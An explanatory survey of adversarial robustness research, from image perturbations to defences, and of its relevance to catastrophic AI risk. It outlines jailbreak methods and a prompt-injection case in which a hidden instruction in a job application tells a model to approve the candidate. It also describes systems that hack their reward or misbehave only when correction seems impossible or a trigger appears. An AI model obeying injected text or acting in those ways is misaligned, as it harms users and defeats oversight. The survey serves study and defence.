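# Adversarial robustness research and catastrophic AI risk: how judgments of its relevance changed and which held up

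## Adversarial examples and how to test a judgment about research

Adversarial robustness research is the branch of machine learning that studies inputs chosen to make a system fail, called adversarial examples, and ways to prevent those failures. In the standard case, someone changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it wrongly. A system's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps behaving as intended while someone searches for such inputs.

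Researchers have disagreed for a decade about whether adversarial robustness research is relevant to catastrophic risk from AI. Around 2016, several AI safety researchers counted it among the problems worth working on. Many people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, later set it aside as security work. Interest returned when users found ways to get chatbots to do what developers had trained them to refuse.

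### What an adversarial example is

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. The program found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set, the network classified all the altered images as "ostrich", and the paper magnifies the differences tenfold to display them.

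Random noise does far less harm than tailored changes. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it got none right when the changes were tailored, even though they were roughly a sixteenth as large. The tailored images also fooled other networks trained from scratch, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, so an attacker can sometimes prepare an attack on one model and use it on another. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing similar attacks earlier in 2013.

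*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the picture most people remember. A network correctly classifies an image of a panda, but classifies it as a gibbon, with high confidence, after each pixel value changes by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This error is surprising because a person sees nothing unfamiliar in the altered image. By contrast, people expect a classifier trained only on cats and dogs to fail on a fish, an example from a primer on the subject by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

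To state this exactly, write the image as a list of numbers $x$, its correct label as $y$, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation bound, the most that the rules allow. If the model mislabels $x+\delta$, the attack has worked.

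According to Goodfellow, researchers limit changes to an image to $\varepsilon$ so that they can test a classifier on images outside the dataset without paying people to label each one. A picture close enough to a known panda is still a panda. $\varepsilon$ should therefore be as large as it can be without changing the right answer, and Goodfellow calls it a misconception that researchers want the changes to be imperceptible. Goodfellow also prefers a wider definition of "adversarial example", taken from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. That includes a photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag, taken to confuse a vision model.

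### Why many tiny changes add up

A simple linear classifier can show the mechanism. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the 8-bit scale.

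To push a cat towards "dog", the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change moves the total by only about 0.003, but all of them move it the same way. The shift is the bound times the average weight times the number of values:

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.1 \times 3072 \approx 9.6.$$

If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, it gives an image with a total of 4.8 a 99.2% probability of being a cat. The attack changes the total to −4.8 and the probability to 0.8%, though the shift may be somewhat smaller because values already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move. A model that fails under this attack can still withstand random noise, because changes in random directions mostly cancel out. With every weight at 0.1, random changes of the same size would typically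 shift the total by about 0.17.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss would rise as each pixel value rises, and then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. It takes only one step and very little computation. This crude method fools many kinds of network, which is decent but not conclusive evidence for the linear explanation. Theorists have kept looking for the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the subject for the type of network common in image recognition.

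### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to find inputs on which the model fails, add them to its training with the correct labels, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this procedure as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

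The inner maximisation is the attack on one image. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss. In practice, the program draws a batch of images and starts at a random point within the bound around each. It takes several small steps that raise the loss, moving the image back within the bound whenever a step takes it outside. Then it updates the model on the altered images and repeats the process, running the attack again because each update changes the model.

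The formula is attractive because a worst-case loss near zero means that no permitted attack works. But the inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network. The program finds a bad perturbation but can't certify that it is the worst, so a model may look safe because the attack was weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that the simpler version helped. Their one-step attack fooled a digit classifier on 89.4% of images before adversarial training and on 17.9% after it, whereas training on random noise left the error between 86% and 90%. Later attacks broke most of the defences other researchers proposed.

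### Threat models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A claim of robustness has meaning only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model because without one no experiment could prove a defence wrong. They also hold that the attacker should know how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and they consider a test against anything weaker to be of very little use.

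The small-perturbation rule is one threat model among many. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) order attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who must leave an image looking unchanged to those who can submit any input. In one of their examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will tolerate the result, so a bound on pixel changes does not describe the limits on this attacker.

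The field moved to the free end of that range when it began studying language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what it was trained to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists methods that include role-play, translation into a less common language, and encoding a request in base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters). None of these starts from an innocent input that the attacker must stay close to. Limiting the change made sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture, and a model that says "dog" after an attacker has turned a cat into a dog has made no mistake. Jailbreaks don't need that limit, because a recipe for a weapon is forbidden whatever the prompt looks like.

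Success is also harder to define. An image label is either right or wrong, but somebody has to judge whether a page of text about explosives would help a bomber. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which remains largely unsolved. They add that automatic search finds worse failures than people do for images, but that people were still finding the worst language model failures by hand at the time they wrote, so passing an automatic test was weak evidence that a language model was safe.

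Prompt injection is a different attack, which Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complains that people keep confusing with jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the case of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. In a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's restrictions. Here the user is the victim. David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no built-in boundary between them. (The American taxonomy uses "prompt injection" more broadly and includes a direct form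 in which the user is the attacker.)

### What makes research relevant to catastrophe

Robustness matters in different ways for two kinds of catastrophe. Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause mass harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's strategy paper, concentrates on these two and gives less attention to plain mistakes, on the grounds that ordinary testing and engineering work well when no adversary is involved.

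Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A model that faithfully carries out its user's wishes is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they list robustness among the remedies. The claim that "robustness matters for AI safety" is therefore too vague to check, because it might be true of misuse and false of misalignment.

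Research is catastrophe-relevant, in the sense needed here, if its success would make some catastrophe noticeably less likely or less severe. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a rough decomposition:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}.$$

The multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by moving away from the town, or vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Robustness research also reduces vulnerability. For misuse, the hazard would be a model's ability to help make a weapon, exposure would depend on who can reach that model, and vulnerability would be how easily people can get past its refusals. If the model has no dangerous knowledge, a perfect defence against jailbreaks doesn't prevent any catastrophe.

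Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every paper to show how it would directly prevent a disaster, because research can also help by making safety features cheaper or by changing what a field expects of its members. That is fair, but it makes relevance very easy to claim, since nearly any competent work on reliability could qualify. There is also no established way to measure relevance. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, assessed 29 research directions for their possible benefit to human survival and described their own method as "very far from maturity".

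Adversarial search is directly relevant to rare disasters in at least one way. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Someone deliberately searching for the failure might find it. This matters for high-stakes reliability, where a single failure could be catastrophic even if the system performs well on average.

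### Five judgments and three tests

Since 2016 researchers have given at least five answers to the question of what adversarial robustness has to do with catastrophe:

- It is a concrete safety problem, a present-day case of systems departing from their designers' intentions that researchers can study before the dangerous systems exist.
- It is a security niche, real enough but a matter for people who protect particular products, with little bearing on misaligned AI.
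- It is a problem that capability will solve, because a model that understands the world well enough will stop making such errors.
- It is a need of alignment methods, because these use some models to train or judge others, and a model under training may learn to exploit its judge's errors.
- It is a need of misuse safeguards, because refusals and filters protect the public only if they withstand people who are trying to get past them.

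Each of these judgments can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so checking whether it held up takes more than one test. One test is whether its prediction came true. Few of the judgments came with a number or a date, so the prediction usually has to be inferred from the argument. For example, if capability solves the problem, stronger models should resist adaptive attacks better even when nobody has trained them to.

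A separate test is whether the stated reason was right. If models in 2026 turned out to be much harder to attack than their predecessors, the forecast behind the capability judgment would look correct. But if the improvement had come from adversarial training and added filters, the forecast would have been right by luck, and it would give no grounds for expecting the next model to be safe without them.

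The remaining test, and the hardest to apply, is whether acting on the judgment helped. That depends on what would have happened otherwise, including whether other people would have done the same work. One more researcher can add little to an important subject if companies already pay hundreds of people to work on it. This is why it matters how neglected a problem is, meaning how little work it gets compared with its importance. Whether a research programme met its goal is not a simple guide either, because a programme can fail and still produce methods that somebody later needs, or achieve a goal that turns out to have nothing to do with the danger.

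## The case for adversarial examples as a safety problem, 2016 to 2018

A handful of papers and posts, mostly by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the view that adversarial examples are a concrete safety problem. They gave different reasons for it, and the best-known paper of the period gave the subject only a few lines. Some of them share authors. Paul Christiano, for instance, co-wrote two of the papers and published a proposal of his own. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had never worked together.

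### Adversarial inputs as a kind of reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take the quickest route (side effects), turn off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking), throw out somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight), or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). The fifth problem is distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training, as when a robot trained in an office works in a factory.

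The paper's section on distributional shift never mentions adversarial examples, though they too are inputs unlike the training data. It describes cases in which nobody chose the inputs to cause errors, such as a speech recogniser that assigns high confidence to wrong transcriptions of noisy speech, and a robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. The section's goal is a system that usually performs well in new conditions and detects when it doesn't, so that it can ask for help or act cautiously.

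"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. A reinforcement learning system learns from a numerical reward, which sometimes depends on an abstract judgment, such as whether an office is clean. A neural network may have to learn to make that judgment, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the network gives a very high score to an odd situation that doesn't deserve it, training rewards the system for finding that situation and bringing it about, even without an outside attacker. The paper describes the system as having an adversarial relationship with its own reward function.

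"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking. One is "counterexample resistance", which uses methods such as adversarial training to harden the learned parts of the system, with the caveat that it could address only some forms of the problem. For example, adversarial training wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from shutting its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, because its network isn't misreading the image. Another remedy is to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a person would rate low. That agent would be a kind of red team, meaning people or programs assigned to find a system's failures before others do.

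*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes five research problems, and adversarial robustness is not one of them. The paper mentions deliberate attacks by people only near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Amodei and colleagues supported work on security and expected it to overlap with their own subject. OpenAI's website summary of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, covers all five problems without mentioning adversarial inputs.

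The paper did give a general reason for studying safety on present-day systems, which Dario Amodei explained in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016). He had found warnings about smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking, but he believed researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that already existed. He expected this to leave them better equipped to think about the more distant scenarios if those arrived. Much of the later case for adversarial examples depends on this prediction that the lessons will carry over.

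### Edge cases and toxic sandwiches

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with very capable AI, connected the altered panda image to future systems more directly. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 conference talk, Taylor considered an AI system whose goal is to make a sandwich. Many useless or harmful things technically count as sandwiches, including gigantic and toxic ones, and people rarely think to rule them out. A system that searches a wider range of solutions than people do would find more of these edge cases, so Taylor expected them to become more common and more hazardous. Taylor's present-day example was the panda image that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon.

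One remedy in the talk is a "conservative concept", which accepts only clear cases. For example, the system would reject some good sandwiches to avoid accepting a poisonous one.

The analogy between the toxic sandwich and the panda is loose. In both cases, a search through many possibilities finds one where a high score doesn't match what people intended. But a toxic sandwich really is a sandwich, so the mistake lies in what people asked for. With the panda, the classifier is wrong to report a gibbon, and a better classifier would fix that error without solving the sandwich problem. Taylor also explicitly assumed that future AI would resemble a more powerful version of present machine learning, and called this plausible without being confident of it.

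### Red teams and learning with catastrophes

Taylor also referred readers to Christiano's May 2016 work on red teams and on learning with catastrophes. That work is the most developed argument of the period because it describes a procedure that could in principle prevent a disaster.

Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. Machine learning normally improves a system by letting it make mistakes and correcting them, which doesn't work when the first mistake is unacceptable. He proposes letting the system make its mistakes in invented situations instead.

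An agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode leaves a transcript, the record of what the agent observed and did. During training, a judge can look at any transcript, including one from an episode that never took place, and say whether it is catastrophic. The judge should call it that only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones, which people have a right to expect it to handle. Once the agent is at work in the world there is no time to consult the judge. With unlimited computing power, the developers could then proceed as follows:

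1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent, and go back to the first step.
3. When no environment produces a catastrophic transcript, let the agent act in the real world.

This loop is guaranteed to end if the agent learns competently. The number of catastrophic transcripts it needs is at most the time the agent takes to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophes, plus the number of episodes. The guarantee depends on such a policy existing whatever the environment does. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decision and not only the outcome, since an environment could always produce a disaster that no action would have averted.

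The exhaustive search in the first step is impractical, because even an environment that gives the agent only 100 yes-or-no observations can do so in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. Christiano therefore replaces it with a second program, the red team, which learns to find catastrophes. Before each real episode, the two programs play a game in which the red team makes up the agent's surroundings step by step and the agent responds. If the result is catastrophic, the red team receives a reward of +1 and the agent trains on the transcript with a reward of −1. Otherwise the red team receives −1. They repeat the game until the red team has failed $N$ times in a row, and then the agent moves on to the real episode.

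This is adversarial training without a perturbation bound. The attacker can invent a whole situation instead of adjusting pixels, and a judge's verdict replaces the correct label. As with images, the agent may pass only because the attacker was weak. If the red team has a probability $p$ of winning any one game, the agent passes $N$ games in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$, so an agent that would fail 1% of games has about a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. More games reduce that chance, but they can't reveal a kind of failure the red team doesn't know how to look for.

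Christiano's argument matters most for a system that misbehaves only once its developers can no longer retrain it or switch it off. Their ordinary corrections would miss the dangerous behaviour, because the system would not show it while they could still respond. A red team could simulate a situation in which correction seemed impossible, see what the system did, and use the result in training while the developers could still correct it.

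This works only if the red team can produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour. A system might misbehave only when its input contains a particular password, which an outside attacker would have almost no chance of guessing. Or it might misbehave only when it sees some sign of a real opportunity that the red team can't fake. The judge also has to recognise a catastrophe, and a powerful system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a person. Christiano proposed making the judge a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training, which shifts a large part of the difficulty to building the judge. He thought the approach had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own, but that other techniques could supplement it.

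Christiano also suggested that hardening classifiers against adversarial images might be a prerequisite for the wider programme, even though a misread photograph is not itself a catastrophe. If researchers can't protect a classifier against tiny changes to a picture, they have little prospect of protecting an agent against every situation a red team can devise. He acknowledged that adding adversarial images to the training data had not solved even the image problem.

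### OpenAI's argument in 2017

In February 2017, Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors, writing for OpenAI, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term and that was difficult enough to require serious research. They also considered adversarial examples a good aspect of security to work on.

The post's main reason for treating adversarial examples as a safety problem was that they let researchers make some progress on a subject that is otherwise hard to study. People who think about AI safety usually ask how to make systems much more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend. Adversarial examples show that simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways. The post also described attacks that went beyond altering digital image files. If someone prints an altered picture of a washer and photographs it with an ordinary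 phone, a classifier can still label it a safe. Small changes to what a game-playing agent sees can make it move its Pong paddle down when it should move up.

According to the post, only two methods had provided a significant defence, and attackers with more computing power could easily break both. The methods were adversarial training and defensive distillation, in which a model learns from the probabilities that an earlier model assigns to each label, so that its outputs vary more smoothly.

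Goodfellow and his co-authors used a thought experiment to explain why defences fail. Suppose a classifier stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so an attacker can't tell which changes are bringing the picture closer to "cat". But every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can show the classifier a set of pictures, record its answers, train a substitute model to imitate them, and attack the substitute, whose probabilities are visible. The resulting pictures often fool the original as well. This kind of defence, called gradient masking, makes the classifier's weaknesses harder to find but doesn't remove them. OpenAI found that adversarial training and defensive distillation both unintentionally did some gradient masking.

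The post gives further reasons for pessimism. Nobody had theoretical tools good enough to prove that a defence rules out a set of attacks. A model has to give a good answer for every possible input, although it normally receives only a tiny fraction of them. And every defence that OpenAI had tested remained vulnerable to an adaptive attack. These reasons don't suggest that researchers were about to solve the problem, so the claim that they could address it in the short term makes more sense as a claim that they could already run experiments on it.

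Others were somewhat more hopeful. Krakovna (2017), in the conference report *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, judged that attacks were still ahead but that defence was "starting to catch up". The evidence included new ways of detecting adversarial images and the first experiments with adversarial training of larger models, which also showed that models with more capacity resisted attacks better. Later attacks on published defences showed that this judgment was premature.

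### What laboratories and funders did

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that Google Brain ran at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference to speed up work on attacks and defences. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the much more ambitious goal of building systems that never make a confident mistake on any clear input. Its co-authors included Christiano and Goodfellow.

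In their contest, a model must tell a bird from a bicycle, the simplest task they could find that still needs machine learning. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it must get at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures right, so it can't win by always abstaining. Attackers see all the code and can submit any picture, provided that every human judge agrees it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. A single confident wrong answer breaks the defence. The first model to survive 90 days was to win half the prize money.

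Brown and colleagues argued that a model meeting this standard would be safe from accidents as well as attacks. This follows because a model that never makes a confident mistake on a clear input doesn't make one by accident either. Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee the same safety, since a model can withstand every permitted change to a picture and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of picture. Brown and colleagues conceded that the standard might be achievable only for tasks where the right answer is unambiguous, which excludes much of what people want from AI.

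DeepMind included adversaries in its safety agenda without tying the idea to images. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid-based games to represent eight safety problems, which they chose with very powerful future agents in mind. Each game has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers want. They called a problem one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if the two are the same but something else makes good behaviour difficult. Robustness to adversaries is one of the four robustness problems.

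In the game for that problem, the agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice and puts the reward there. In another, a foe puts it in the box the agent is least likely to choose, so the agent has to be unpredictable. In the third, the placement is random. Leike and colleagues mention adversarial examples as related research, but this foe is another participant in the game with its own aims, and resistance to altered pixels would not help against it. Two standard learning agents did not solve the eight games satisfactorily.

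In 2018 DeepMind divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. DeepMind (2019) listed robustness to small perturbations among the properties that researchers might want to check when testing a model, along with constraints to avoid catastrophic failures.

Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $100,000 for machine-learning security research at Stanford University by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It considered Tramèr a very strong student, and it expected excellent research of this kind, which examines the worst-case behaviour of models, to be very important for AI safety. It described the gift as a small nudge to the field. It also gave $6,771 to support a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Later, it gave Stanford $330,792 over three years for Dimitris Tsipras to study adversarial robustness,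 which it described as a means to improve AI safety. Catherine Olsson, one of the people behind the bird-or-bicycle contest, investigated that grant.

### Which premises had arguments behind them

The argument for studying adversarial examples to reduce the risk from advanced AI holds only if these examples resemble the failures that would make such AI dangerous, researchers can make progress on them now, and the resulting methods carry over to later systems.

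The arguments for the claimed resemblance varied in quality. OpenAI argued that systems already behave in ways their designers don't intend, but that is true of any software bug. Amodei and colleagues had a better argument because they named a mechanism: a system that searches for reward will exploit errors in whatever network provides the reward. Christiano added that control and security problems were basically the same, and that the technical difficulties would probably appear in security first because attackers look for situations in which a system fails. However, an AI system may have opportunities that no outside attacker has, and failures that depend on those opportunities need not appear in security work first.

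There was also mixed evidence of progress. Researchers could easily measure attacks and defences, and adversarial training had reduced errors on some tests. But they also reported that stronger attacks still succeeded.

Researchers mostly assumed that the methods would carry over. Amodei and colleagues thought that empirical work on present systems was likely to help against both short-term and long-term risks, and Open Philanthropy said it expected the methods to carry over but gave no argument. Christiano came closest to giving one, because his procedure for preventing catastrophes uses the same loop as adversarial training on images, but he said only that success on images might be a prerequisite. Image recognition already offered a reason for doubt. Brown and colleagues pointed out that defending a classifier against small changes to every pixel does not protect it against someone who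 rotates the picture slightly.

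## What research on small image perturbations achieved

Image classification under a perturbation bound is the best test of whether researchers could make progress, because they have studied it more and measured it more exactly than any other form of adversarial robustness. Most measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker can usually change each colour value by at most 8/255. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they have tried. An undefended classifier scores about zero. The best model on the main public leaderboard scored 75.28% in July 2026, but many defences proposed along the way gave little or no protection.

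### How defences hid the errors

An attacker who can see inside a model usually finds an adversarial image by following the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking, which OpenAI described in 2017, disrupts this search but leaves the model's errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common gradient masking was.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each defence claimed it would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the limits the designers had set for the attacker.

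Some of the defences first cleaned the image with a filter meant to remove the perturbation, and the filter had no usable gradient. If $g$ is the filter and $f$ is the classifier, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the real filter when classifying the image, but pretend that it did nothing when computing the gradient:

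$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each step then goes in a slightly wrong direction, but after enough steps the attacker still reaches an image that fools the system.

Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient was different every time, and the attackers averaged it over many random alterations. A few defences put the image through a long repeated calculation that made the gradient tiny or enormous. For these, the attackers searched only among images that the calculation would leave unchanged.

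Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy when tested on their own, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, which Athalye and colleagues only partly broke, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

The study also gave researchers ways to notice masking in their own results. A many-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker who can see the model should do better than one who can't. An attacker allowed to change a picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If any of these doesn't happen, the attack is probably a poor one.

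### Better tests and thirteen more failures

Testing improved, with adaptive attacks used on almost no defences in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent leading conferences, although the designers of almost every one had tested it with adaptive attacks. They could usually reduce accuracy to that of an undefended model.

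Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack built for a different one, without adapting it. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would have failed. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have, because the weak attack they used in training missed many adversarial examples.

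One of the thirteen defences kept only the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the output jumps around and the gradient is little help in choosing how to alter the image, as the designers intended. An attacker can get around this by running the model on many nearby images and estimating the general slope from the outputs.

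Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to show a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of what share of all defences would fail. But they chose them before knowing which ones they could break, and expert reviewers had accepted every one. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen.

Combining defences did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports tests of several combinations, including a set of detectors meant to work together to catch altered images. Attacks designed for each combination succeeded with small changes to the images, and the combinations were not much harder to beat than their component defences.

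Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both of the larger studies, gave a more recent example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A paper at a top computer security conference had presented a classifier with 92% accuracy when not under attack. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on part of the test set, accuracy rose to 100%. The increase showed that the attack was moving in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

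### What adversarial training and extra data achieved

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The main evidence that it works is that later attacks have not done much better than those its developers used. It also needs more data than ordinary training, because the model has to classify every permitted version of a picture correctly as well as the original.

Much of the later progress came from supplying that data. A 2019 model that also learned from unlabelled photographs has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. Researchers then began generating artificial photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them artificial, compared with 50,000 in the original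 CIFAR-10 training set. The network reached 73.71%.

This is expensive. Attacking each image in ten steps makes a round of training about nine times as costly as usual. To find out what more spending would buy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

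where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ stays. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what they used for their largest training runs. That is a long way to extend a curve, so the exact number means little, but it does suggest that bigger training runs alone won't finish the job.

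Adversarial training also makes models worse at classifying unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 averaged 87.5% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. Part of the gap comes from the ordinary classifier's better design. The 41 models that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design lost an average of 7.9 percentage points.

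Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, but this loss has shrunk over time. The most robust model now gets 93.6% of unaltered images right. It still makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them as the best ordinary classifier, which would be hard to accept in a product that rarely faces attackers.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to a particular image can alter the model's answer, though the proof doesn't show that the answer is right. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study because a better attack can't overturn a valid proof.

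The proof is easy for a linear classifier. In the cat-and-dog example, the attacker could shift the total by at most 9.6, so any cat picture with a total above 9.6 is safe. For a deep network, a program can start with the range of values each pixel might take and calculate the possible range of every later value, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no attack within those pixel ranges can succeed.

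These ranges are wider than necessary because they include combinations of values that no single picture could produce. The excess grows with each layer, so the program fails to certify many images that are safe. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this limits what the network can learn and lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

Another method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label would receive at least a share $p$ of the votes, the answer can't change within a distance of

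$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

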